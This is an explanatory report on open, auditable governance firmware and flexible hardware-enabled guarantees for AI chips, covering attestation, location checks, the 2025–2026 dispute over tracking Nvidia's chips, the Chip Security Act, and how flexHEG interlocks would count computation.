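# Open, auditable governance firmware and flexible hardware-enabled guarantees for AI chips

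## What is governance firmware, and what would make it open?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs), such as the H100. Firmware is the low-level code stored on a device that controls its hardware. Governance firmware reports on or restricts how someone uses an AI chip, under a rule or an agreement. The rule might come from an export-control office, a domestic regulator, or a treaty between states that do not trust each other.

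Chips attract this attention because they are hard to copy. Anyone can duplicate data and algorithms and send them around the world, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), but advanced chips come from very few suppliers. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC dominates manufacturing, and ASML dominates the supply of the machines used to make them. High-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule that applies only to them would not affect nearly everyone else's electronics.

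The most developed open proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie, Aarne and colleagues set out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). It would seal each AI chip and a guarantee processor inside a secure enclosure that reveals tampering or responds to it. The guarantee processor is a small, auditable processor that observes the AI chip and checks or enforces rules.

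### How a chip signs a claim

All of these schemes rely on digital signatures. The signer has two mathematically linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can use the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If somebody changes one character of the message, the check fails, and nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a new signature that passes.

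Secure boot applies this to firmware. The manufacturer signs each release, and at start-up the chip checks the signature against an approved public key and does not run anything that fails. An old release with a known hole still carries a valid signature, so rollback protection adds a counter that can only go up, and the chip rejects any version below the number stored there. The checking starts from the root of trust, the small part of a chip that must work correctly for all its other security checks to be reliable. On the H100, the root of trust depends on keys that Nvidia fuses onto the chip during manufacture, as Ansari explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

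Attestation is a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. If an inspector wants to know which firmware chip 4471 runs, the inspector sends it a random number, say 83106, so that the owner cannot replay an old answer. The chip computes a hash of its firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the code changes. It then writes a message such as "chip 4471, firmware 9f3c, minimum version 12, challenge 83106" and signs it with a private key that never leaves the chip. The inspector checks the signature with the public key that the manufacturer recorded for chip 4471. If the owner changes the 12 to a 13 in transit, the check fails.

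A valid answer shows that something holding chip 4471's key produced that message just now. It does not show what firmware 9f3c does, that the circuit computed the fingerprint correctly, or that nobody has extracted the key and put it in another machine. Published source code helps with the first, but the other two are hardware problems and are harder to solve.

Mechanisms like these are already in everyday use. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that iPhones use on-chip mechanisms to block unauthorized apps, Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers, and some multiplayer games use them to prevent cheating. But the report warns that manufacturers do not typically build the commercial versions to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to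 the chip.

### What it could prove and what it could forbid

Governance firmware could confirm roughly where a chip is. A server at a known location sends a challenge, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The owner can make the chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look nearer without moving its signing key closer to the server. The estimate is usually precise to the level of a country.

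Governance firmware could also require a licence for the chip to keep running. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a design in which a regulator signs a small file containing a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of, for example, 10¹⁵ clock cycles. The chip checks that the file names only that chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible figure, and that the signature matches the regulator's public key, which is stored in the signed firmware. It then records the licence number and starts counting down the allowance. At two billion cycles a second, the allowance lasts a little under six days, after which the chip halts until it receives a new file.

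Counting computation is more ambitious. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one step of arithmetic on decimal numbers. In the flexHEG design, guarantee processors attach signed "receipts" to intermediate results. If three devices contribute X, Y and Z FLOP to a model, a later receipt can give the sum, or state only that the total fell below an agreed limit. An auditor who sees only the last receipt learns nothing else about the model. Receipts could also help show that a data center is not running secret training, because if its declared workloads add up to its whole capacity, no room remains for it. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge open problems, including how to stop a developer from disguising extra computation as training data.

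Location checks and receipts are forms of verification, in which the chip proves what its user did and people decide what to do about it. A licence is a form of enforcement, because the chip refuses to do some work without one. The engineering difference is small, since a device that can check a claim can usually also block work that fails the check, but the political difference is large. If a chip needs a current licence for all its work, whoever issues licences holds a remote off-switch. According to Petrie and colleagues, expiring licences are the only reliable way to build such a switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block any stop signal. *Resourced Authority*, a 2026 paper on governing AI agents, treats whoever holds the licence-signing key as the governing authority, whatever the formal arrangements are.

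Enforcement also requires stronger hardware protection. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection, so a casing that shows signs of tampering may be enough to deter it, provided inspectors visit. Those signs won't deter an overt adversary, which is willing to break the rules openly. For promises about future use, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) therefore calls for an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or get around the rules.

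A middle option is the binding commitment, a rule that an owner voluntarily places on its own chips and cannot remove for a fixed time. Two rivals could each bind their chips on condition that the other does the same.

### Two distrusts

The party checking a chip fears that the chip's owner will cheat. The owner has the chip in its own building, has as much time as it wants, and may have help from a state's laboratories. It might try to load altered firmware, restore a version that predates the restrictions, use one licence on thousands of chips, or move chips to an undeclared data center.

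Owners also worry about the mechanism, because it sits close to their most valuable computation and holds secrets they cannot read. It might leak model designs or military work through a covert channel, a hidden path for information the device is not supposed to send. It might also sabotage results, or let a foreign government switch off a whole data center in a crisis. Ansari considers the main objection to remote disablement political, since it would create a single point of geopolitical leverage that many states would find unacceptable.

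Under a treaty, each state would be both the verifier of its rival's chips and the owner of its own. Petrie and Aarne's design goals reflect both roles. They include resistance to physical and remote attack, no backdoors for surveillance or control, and no deliberate flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees.

These goals conflict. The standard defences against a cheating owner are a sealed casing, unreadable keys and a block on unsigned code, but each also stops an honest owner from looking inside. The proposed solution is openness, which means publishing everything about the mechanism except the keys.

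*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), adds further assurances. The device would never "phone home" without the owner's permission and review, and could work in a facility with no outside connection. Owners could compile firmware updates themselves from public source code, and the device would accept an update only if a quorum of authorized parties had signed it. These assurances protect owners less if the chip stops working unless it gets an update every three months, as the report suggests it might, because an owner could read an unwelcome update but could hardly refuse it. The report therefore proposes a permanently approved fallback, a minimal set of rules to which any chip could return.

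The report also argues that governments could already achieve much the same surveillance by restricting chip sales to licensed cloud companies and making those companies monitor their customers. This is a fair answer to citizens worried about their own government, but it does little for a state worried about a foreign government.

### Degrees of openness

"Open" here means that the chip's owner can inspect the firmware, though how much they can inspect varies a good deal. This is narrower than in ordinary open-source software, where users may also change the code and run their own version. A chip with secure boot would reject the owner's version.

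| What the maker opens | What an outsider can check | What the outsider must still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Source code, to selected reviewers | The reviewers can look for backdoors and mistakes in the code they see | The reviewers themselves, and that the chip runs this code |
| Source code, to everyone | Anyone can make the same search | That the released firmware came from this source |
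| A reproducible build | Anyone can compile the source, get an identical binary, and compare its hash with the one the chip attests | That the hardware runs the code faithfully and reports it honestly |
| The chip's logic | Whether the circuits for secure boot, keys and attestation contain a flaw or a hidden function | That the physical layout matches the logic |
| The physical layout | Whether the drawing for the factory matches the published logic | That the factory followed the drawing |
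| Finished chips, for inspection | Whether a sampled chip matches the layout | The chips nobody sampled, and changes too small to see |

The chip's logic here means its register-transfer-level (RTL) code, the source code for the digital circuits before engineers turn it into a physical layout. A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip made during design or at the foundry, the factory that manufactures chips from a supplied layout. A reproducible build does not protect against a trojan, because the firmware can be exactly what everyone agreed on even if the circuit running it has been altered.

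The rows do not have to be reached in order. A government could let a rival's laboratory cut chips apart without publishing any code, but the laboratory would then have to work out the design itself before it could tell whether anything was wrong. Petrie and colleagues imagine starting with roughly this kind of mix, in which states share design documents and source code with the other side's experts, then take sampled components apart to see whether they match. Governance firmware added to an existing proprietary chip would normally get no further than the third row. Petrie and Aarne concede that auditors may find such firmware harder to verify than code on a dedicated guarantee processor.

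In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that reviewers can read a complete published design and still miss what is wrong with it. They point to DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, two published encryption standards in which people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of planting subtle weaknesses. They propose requiring designers to justify each choice against the alternatives, or having the rival states design the system together from scratch. They expect after-the-fact review to work best for firmware, software and chip logic. They are much less hopeful about the casing, because physical tamper protection is a younger science and does not lend itself to mathematical proof.

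### From export controls to flexHEG

The proposals grew out of American export policy. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department, which restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, asked for comment on technical mechanisms that could support the restrictions. In January 2024 a CNAS report introduced the term "on-chip governance mechanisms" and proposed a hardened security module on every high-end AI chip, which CNAS thought leading firms could develop in 18 months to four years. A report the same month from RAND, an American research institute, described Offline Licensing, which would cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its performance, and Fixed Set, which would allow fast connections only within an approved group of chips. Petrie, whose design followed in April 2024, argued that a firmware update could add a basic licensing scheme to existing chips within a year.

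In August 2024, a memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), applied the idea to rules that several countries would set together, rather than to one country's export rules. Any feasible way of bypassing the check, even sophisticated tampering, should permanently disable the chip (one suggested means was nanothermite, an incendiary material), and the parties should be able to change the rules without changing the hardware. The memo's goals were to have prototypes by the end of 2025 and to eliminate the need for chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. The interim report, published the same month, made a fully open-source design the condition for everyone's trust.

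David "davidad" Dalrymple's original concept was a device that enforced an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, reported nothing to any authority, and rejected any future rule that would make it start reporting. In the three reports of April 2025, commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann judged much of this infeasible, at least for early versions. A chip cannot observe malicious intent, and nobody can yet define many safety properties precisely enough for a chip to test. Tamper protection had also never been widely used, so nobody could justify trusting it completely. Occasional physical inspections were therefore necessary in practice, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. For these reasons, the reports treat verification without enforcement as a major alternative to on-chip rules.

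Time was the other difficulty. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, but they roughly estimated that hardware built into the chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips at the frontier, counting from the day a manufacturer began work. Avoiding that wait is much of the appeal of firmware updates and retrofittable parts. In April 2026 Ansari sorted 20 hardware mechanisms by readiness and placed flexHEG's verifiable claims among those that still needed research and development.

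## What has the dispute over tracking Nvidia's chips shown?

While flexHEG was still a proposal, Nvidia and two governments began arguing about a much simpler mechanism, a check on which country a chip is in. Nvidia had to reassure both China, which feared that its chips already had such a check, and American lawmakers, who wanted to require one.

### The H20 and Nvidia's denial

The dispute began with the H20, a less powerful relative of the H100 that Nvidia designed to stay within US export limits so that it could sell the chip in China. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip and hand over supporting documents. A backdoor is a way into a system that its maker hides from its owner.

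The regulator published no test results, code or captured network traffic. It pointed out that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to carry tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described the technology for locating Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely as mature. The Decoder's *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports* reports a similar claim by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, that much of the technology for tracking already exists and that some of it is built into Nvidia's chips. But these statements concern what Nvidia could do, and are not evidence that it had put such functions in the H20.

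Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On August 5 its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., published a blog post titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that nobody can reserve a secret control for the right people, because hackers and hostile states will look for it too. He cited as a precedent the Clipper chip, an encryption chip with built-in government access that the US government promoted in 1993 and later abandoned, after researchers found flaws in it. He distinguished hidden controls from features like "find my phone", which owners choose to switch on.

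That is a good argument for why Nvidia would not want a kill switch, but the post came with no firmware source, design files or outside audit for a Chinese engineer to check. A buyer could still put an H20 server behind a firewall, record all its traffic for months, or disconnect it from the outside world. Recording would probably catch a chip that regularly reported its position, but it would miss one that was waiting for a command.

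Neither side settled the matter. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20 but did not publish proof of a backdoor. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so discouraging H20 purchases is weak evidence that its experts had found anything.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American tracking proposal was the Chip Security Act, which a bipartisan group led by Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a "destination of concern",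 as far as practicable with the techniques then available.

The Act's definition of a mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site and location signals from the chip. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures, so the Act would not necessarily put any tracking code on a chip.

The department would have two years to assess stronger, "enhanced" mechanisms, and up to two more in which it could require them. The 2025 draft was stricter, allowing 180 days for the basic mechanism and one year for the assessment, and obliging the department to require any enhanced mechanisms it found appropriate. Rehman, who has no legal background, assumes that industry pressure explains the change, and also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. This objection seems right, because a smuggler who knows the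 date can borrow chips to pass the audit.

A separate rule would require a report to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, whenever a mechanism still fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted after a reasonable time for checks or repairs. An owner who keeps its chips offline for security reasons could therefore trigger a report without having moved any chips. The provisions that Rehman quotes all concern what the US government can learn. None requires a chipmaker to publish how its mechanism works or gives a buyer the right to inspect it.

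In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Foster, who cosponsors the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea of technical safeguards with "yeah, of course we can do this", but "never put anything in writing". Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) summarizes the interview.

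Foster's account is one lawmaker's memory of private conversations, and he wants the bill to pass. It also does not directly contradict the association, which speaks for many companies, some of which may have no such technology. But the account is consistent with Nvidia's own work, because Nvidia had been demonstrating location software for months when the association called tracking untested.

The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Congressional negotiators had moved to add it and two other export-control measures to the annual defense bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Beijing objected publicly in July, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three measures, giving what *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*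 (Faisal, 2026) describes as the last approval needed. The tracking bill's chances looked good because Congress has passed the defense bill every year for more than half a century.

### How Fleet Intelligence estimates location

Nvidia's own tool became public in December 2025. Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) described an optional software update that could indicate which country a chip was operating in. Nvidia markets the product, Fleet Intelligence, mainly for fleet management. Besides location, it shows customers whether their GPUs are healthy and working efficiently.

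A client program, or agent, runs on the customer's server and sends readings to a service that Nvidia hosts. The customer sees its whole fleet on a dashboard. The data include IP addresses and time stamps, according to the investor site Parameter. Nvidia calls the data "read-only telemetry" and says it cannot use the service to disable a chip.

An IP address is poor evidence of a chip's location because it shows where traffic appears to enter the internet, and a smuggler can relay traffic through a rented machine in a permitted country. The delay in communication between servers is better evidence. *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) and *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) both report that Nvidia's software uses this delay.

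Suppose a company buys GPUs for a data center in Kuala Lumpur and secretly moves them to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometers away. If a server in Kuala Lumpur sent them a challenge, the reply would take at least 17 milliseconds to arrive at the speed of light, and about 25 over optical fiber. A GPU still in Kuala Lumpur could reply in one or two milliseconds, and no relay can remove the extra delay from Shenzhen.

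A smuggler's best way to defeat the location check is to leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur that answers for the GPU, so the answer must carry the GPU's own signature. Reuters' sources said the software would use the chips' confidential-computing features, which protect data while the chip is working on it and can produce attestations. The location check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's attestation, and anyone who extracts the signing key can make the chip appear to be in Malaysia indefinitely.

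A slow answer may mean that the network is congested or that the GPU is in Shenzhen. If no answer comes, the machine may be switched off, broken or stolen.

These ambiguities affect the main independent assessment, *Tracking AI Chips*, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published in September 2026. It compares methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET favors location signals backed by physical inspections over inventory software, video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in. Signals cost less than inspections when there are many chips to track, but inspectors still have to follow up suspicious cases. CSET concludes that such a system would generate leads and raise smugglers' costs at a "feasible but non-trivial" price. It also warns that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

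CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before BIS settles on any. It also wants one body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales, and a certified third party to run the servers that send the challenges and collect the reports. The third party is meant to avoid a conflict of interest, because a chipmaker running the servers would be reporting on its own customers and would be embarrassed by each diverted chip it found.

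### Which parts are open?

When Nvidia announced the tool, it promised to release the agent's source code. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that a company blog post in May 2026 described Fleet Intelligence as a managed service available as an open-source project. This helps buyers, who can use the agent's code to see which readings it collects and compare them with what leaves the server.

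However, the open agent is only the middle layer of the system. Above it is a service that Nvidia operates. Customers cannot see what happens to the data there, and publishing the server code would not help, because they could not check that Nvidia's machines were running it. Below the agent are the GPU's firmware, which remains proprietary, and the circuits that hold the key and sign the answers. Any hidden function in the GPU would be in those lower layers, and the agent would not detect it, even if it worked as described. The Chinese regulator's question in 2025 was about the chip, so opening the agent's code does not answer it.

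### From option to requirement

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool, which had been largely voluntary, for "non-US Neocloud providers", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs. NVIDIA says customers can use the tool to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, which is a small share of the millions it has sold. NVIDIA also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

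Nvidia's wording of the rule is narrower than the description in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The article describes the rule as covering every foreign cloud company that rents out Nvidia's data-center GPUs, but Nvidia's wording does not clearly cover the large general-purpose clouds, and it leaves out companies and governments that use their chips themselves. The rule also relies on customers to install the software, and a buyer who intends to resell its GPUs in China has little reason to do so.

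Nvidia was under heavy pressure by then. Earlier in November the Commerce Department had tightened its rules on remote access to chips in third countries and begun requiring licences for exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. US authorities were also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that had bought Nvidia chips, over suspected smuggling to China. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it. In October Nvidia had called the diversion of its products "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3 that he did believe people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

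Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so helped its customers get approval for GPUs. He also worried that it would add another layer of compliance for customers who had already passed screening.

In 2025 an owner who distrusted the H20 could disconnect it, which was the only precaution that did not depend on Nvidia's honesty. A cloud company that must run Fleet Intelligence can't do this, because it has to keep a path open from its servers to Nvidia. The company can read the agent's code and block all other traffic, but a chip designed to leak information might still hide it in messages the company has approved.

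### Is a vendor's word enough?

Most buyers of computer hardware already rely on the maker's word, and they have reasons to. Nvidia sells to almost every large technology company and many governments, and a proven kill switch would put much of that business at risk. Security researchers, competitors and Chinese laboratories have had its chips for years, and nobody has published a working kill switch. China had a strong motive to publish one in the summer of 2025, so the fact that it didn't counts somewhat in Nvidia's favor. China might have kept a discovery secret to protect its methods, but then it would have been odd to accuse Nvidia in public.

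American regulators can also accept an imperfect check. BIS wants to find smuggled chips, and a system that some smugglers defeat can still help catch others if inspectors follow up.

Testing a chip from outside is much less effective when someone has deliberately hidden a function. For example, a chip could be built to shut down when it receives a particular 128-bit number and to behave normally otherwise. A laboratory trying a billion numbers every second would need around 10²² years to get through all of the roughly 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Testers might find the function sooner by opening the chip or reading its firmware instead of testing it from outside.

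Updates are a further problem because a test applies only to the firmware on the chip that day, and Nvidia can sign a new version the next. Fleet Intelligence shows how much can change without new hardware. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips had no hidden controls, and four months later it had software that could identify the country a chip was in. This did not contradict the denial, since customers chose whether to install the software. But a buyer who took the denial to mean that nobody could track the chips would have been wrong.

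Nvidia also cannot promise what the law will require. If the Chip Security Act passes and the Commerce Department chooses a mechanism that runs on the chip, Nvidia could have to add it in 2027, even if its 2025 assurances were sincere. Foster intends to introduce a stricter bill that would require an advanced GPU to have a valid licence before it could connect. That requirement would create a remote off-switch, very close to what China accused Nvidia of building.

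How much this matters depends on the buyer. A Malaysian cloud company mostly needs its GPUs to work and its supplier to keep shipping, so Nvidia's assurances, an open agent and some network monitoring are probably enough. A government that plans to run military work on the chips has to worry about a shutdown in a crisis, and nothing it could observe beforehand would rule one out. American officials have a similar problem, because their evidence about where the chips are comes from a system that Nvidia designed and operates. At the December hearing, Scott asked whether such companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). China's regulator had asked Nvidia for documents sixteen months earlier, and Nvidia has not given either government a way to check the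 chip for itself.

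## How would a flexHEG device work?

In the Nvidia dispute, both governments had to rely on the company that designed the chip. A flexHEG device is meant to avoid this. The AI chip stays as it is, and the guarantee processor beside it in the secure enclosure does the checking.

### The parts and the trust they need

The guarantee processor is a general-purpose computer, because nobody yet knows which rules a future agreement would contain. It needs a clock that the owner cannot set back, a source of random numbers, circuits for signing and encryption, and enough memory for months of logs. Petrie and Aarne would like it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, the generation after the H100, so that it could redo a sample of the AI chip's arithmetic. The processor is small, does not have to be especially fast and contains no trade secrets, so its designers can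 publish everything about it, which Nvidia would be unlikely to do for a GPU.

All data and instructions entering or leaving the AI chip must pass through a component called the interlock, so the guarantee processor can inspect the real traffic and block it. If the processor only monitored the chip passively, an attacker might feed it false readings. The interlock can treat the AI chip as a black box, so the chip's maker has to reveal less about its design. But the interlock has to keep up with the chip's speed, and engineers may have to upgrade it as chips get faster, whereas a passive sensor could stay the same for years.

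Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, three of which concern trust: the device must have no backdoors, it must have no deliberate flaws, and outsiders must be able to verify that it works as expected. Without verification, the first two would only be promises. The intended way to verify the device is to publish the processor's design and compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.

As a smaller precaution, Petrie and colleagues would keep the circuit that detects tampering and disables the chip completely separate from the guarantee processor. This would prevent anyone from destroying a data center's chips by sending a command, which is one of China's fears. It would remove one possible kill switch, although an expiring licence would still be another.

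A state that helps design the device might deliberately weaken it. Petrie and Aarne imagine an enclosure that happens to be vulnerable to one kind of laser attack, or an interlock whose wires influence each other in a way an attacker could exploit. They say flaws like these may be very difficult to protect against with any confidence.

### Following data from one chip to another

Suppose a developer is training a model on thousands of chips, and chip A has to send chip B a block of gradients, the numbers used to update the model's weights. Before training started, the developer had declared which chips may communicate. A's guarantee processor reads this declaration, confirms that it lists B, and finds B's public key.

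The device could ask an outside authority to approve the connection and send the key, or it could look the key up in a table stored on the device. The authority would learn the layout of every cluster before work begins. Petrie and Aarne think this might be a useful level of transparency between states, but an owner might fear this kind of reporting. Using the table would let the device find the key without revealing anything to outsiders.

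A's guarantee processor then generates a random session key, encrypts it with B's public key so that only B can decrypt it, and sends it. From then on, A's interlock encrypts every block that leaves and attaches a short tag, which will no longer match if anyone alters the block on the way. B's interlock checks the tag, decrypts the block and passes it to the AI chip. Someone tapping the cable learns nothing about the contents, and a chip that is not on the list cannot join the training run because it has no key.

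During AI training, chips often send the same data to many others at once, so A uses a single session key for all its recipients. An attacker who breaks into B can therefore read whatever A sends to anyone, and can also forge messages from A. Petrie and Aarne suggest that A could occasionally sign a fingerprint of what it has recently sent, using its private key, which it shares with nobody. That would expose forgeries but not stop the eavesdropping.

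### Counting operations without counting them twice

The most fully developed use of this machinery is counting the operations that went into a model. A developer's own reports are not enough, because the developer could claim that 80% of a data center was serving customers when all of it was training one model, or could describe one long training run as several unrelated short ones.

Simply attaching a running total of operations to the data would count work twice whenever data came back to a chip that had already worked on it. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B. B does another 1,000 and returns its own result with a total of 3,000. A adds this to the 2,000 already on its counter and reports 5,000, when the two chips have done only 3,000. Chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so the error would soon become enormous.

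Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log with a separate entry for every chip whose work could have affected its data.

1. The operator turns each AI chip off and on again, which clears its memory. The interlock picks a new session number and sets its own count to zero.
2. Whenever a chip sends data, its interlock puts the entire log in front of it.
3. The receiving interlock adds any entries that it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number.

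If L_A(s) is A's entry for chip s, the interlock sets L_A(s) to max(L_A(s), L_B(s)) for every s when it receives data from B. The total is the sum of the entries. In the example, B returns a log with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's 1,000 and gets the correct total of 3,000. Taking the maximum works because each chip's count can only go up, so the higher number is the more recent one.

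An entry takes 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would be about 30 megabytes. Petrie and Aarne consider this small next to the gigabytes that AI chips typically send each other. But sending the log ahead of a short message would delay the message noticeably, since a fast network card would need about 0.3 milliseconds to send the log. They suggest that intermediate devices could summarize groups of chips if necessary.

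The total is mostly an upper bound, because it includes everything a chip has done since it was switched on, even work for some other job. But it can also be too low. If a thousand chips each try to write a training example and only ten send one back, the log leaves out the other 990 chips, even though the developer needed all thousand attempts to get those ten examples.

A more serious loophole is that a developer could train up to the limit, save the result, and load it, disguised as training data, into a "new" run. To prevent this, the interlock could record a hash of all incoming data, so that an auditor can later confirm having inspected that data and found it to be human-made. Alternatively, the interlock could accept only data that is demonstrably old, for example because its hash appeared on a public blockchain months earlier. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run and a three-month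 delay, a developer would need ten runs and about two and a half years to reach 10²⁷. A delay of a few seconds might be enough to prevent a developer from combining runs in parallel, because chips working on the same model have to exchange results so often.

This also assumes that the interlock can determine how many operations its own chip has done. It could get the number from the chip's performance counters, the instructions sent to the chip, or the chip's power use. The counters are only as trustworthy as the chip, and power use gives only an approximation.

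Counting is easy because even a huge training run reduces to one number per chip. Showing that a run did not use reinforcement learning, for example, is harder, because the guarantee processors would need a record of which operations acted on which data, known as a compute graph. Petrie and Aarne estimate that each chip would add about 10 kilobytes a second to this record. That comes to a gigabyte a second for 100,000 chips, and for a million chips it is more than a solid-state drive can write, so the devices would have to divide the analysis among themselves. Petrie and Aarne think that logging the graph during the run and checking it automatically would be the most important breakthrough a flexHEG project could make, and that it still needs a lot of research.

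### What the encryption would cost

Encrypting everything that passes through an interlock takes computing power. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations a second. Petrie and Aarne assume that protecting one byte takes about 75 operations, roughly 50 to encrypt it and 25 to produce the tag. The share of the chip's computing power this uses is the number of bytes per second times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

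| Traffic | Bytes per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| NVLink, the fast connection between nearby GPUs | 900 billion | About 3% |
| The GPU's own high-bandwidth memory | 3,000 billion | About 11% |
| PCIe, the connection that leads to the wider network | 128 billion | About 0.5% |

The printed formula for PCIe repeats the memory bandwidth by mistake, but 128 billion bytes a second gives the stated result.

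Petrie and Aarne also roughly guess that developers would accept an overhead of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with high-level support. By that standard, PCIe encryption would be acceptable in typical circumstances, NVLink encryption would probably need a regulation requiring it, and memory encryption would need high-level political support. The comparison is crude because dedicated circuits might do the same work more efficiently than these figures imply, and the H100 already has such circuits for PCIe.

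If full encryption added too much overhead, the devices could authenticate only a random sample of blocks, chosen with a secret seed so that an attacker would not know which blocks were authenticated. But then anyone on the network could read the data, and an attacker who changed only a few blocks might go undetected.

### Four ways to get it onto a chip

Petrie and Aarne compare four routes to deployment, which trade security against speed.

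| Route | What changes | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated hardware | The chipmaker builds the new parts into the AI chip or its circuit board | Attackers find it hard to intercept signals that stay inside a chip | It takes years, needs the chipmaker's help and cannot reach chips already sold |
| Retrofitted hardware | Somebody adds a device to a finished board, or replaces a component | It works on existing chips and needs less from the chipmaker | An attacker can detach it more easily |
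| Firmware | A manufacturer signs new code for processors already on the board | It can reach installed chips quickly | Auditors find it harder to check code on a proprietary chip |
| Software | The developer runs a checking program on the server's main processor | Outsiders can write it now | It cannot stop the owner from running something else |

The software route relies on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that can attest to the code they loaded. In 2025, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were already using them to produce signed records of how a developer trained a model. Researchers sometimes find serious security flaws in these environments, and Nvidia did not claim that its version could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

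Software alone can only verify compliance, but combining it with firmware would allow some enforcement without new hardware. The firmware would require a licence that has to be renewed regularly, and the regulator would renew it only after seeing satisfactory records from the software. An attacker could still try to defeat the firmware with a voltage glitch, which disturbs the power supply at the exact moment the chip checks a signature and can make a false signature pass.

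Petrie and Aarne favor a retrofit to the network interface controller (NIC), the component that connects a server to the rest of the data center. Data must pass through it to get from one server to another. Modern NICs contain programmable processors and circuits that can encrypt up to 100 gigabytes a second, and they can read an AI chip's memory directly. Data center owners can also replace them. Amazon puts its own NICs into racks of Nvidia GPUs and already uses such cards as a security boundary in its cloud. A third party could therefore develop a flexHEG NIC without redesigning the GPU, and could adapt it to other companies' AI chips.

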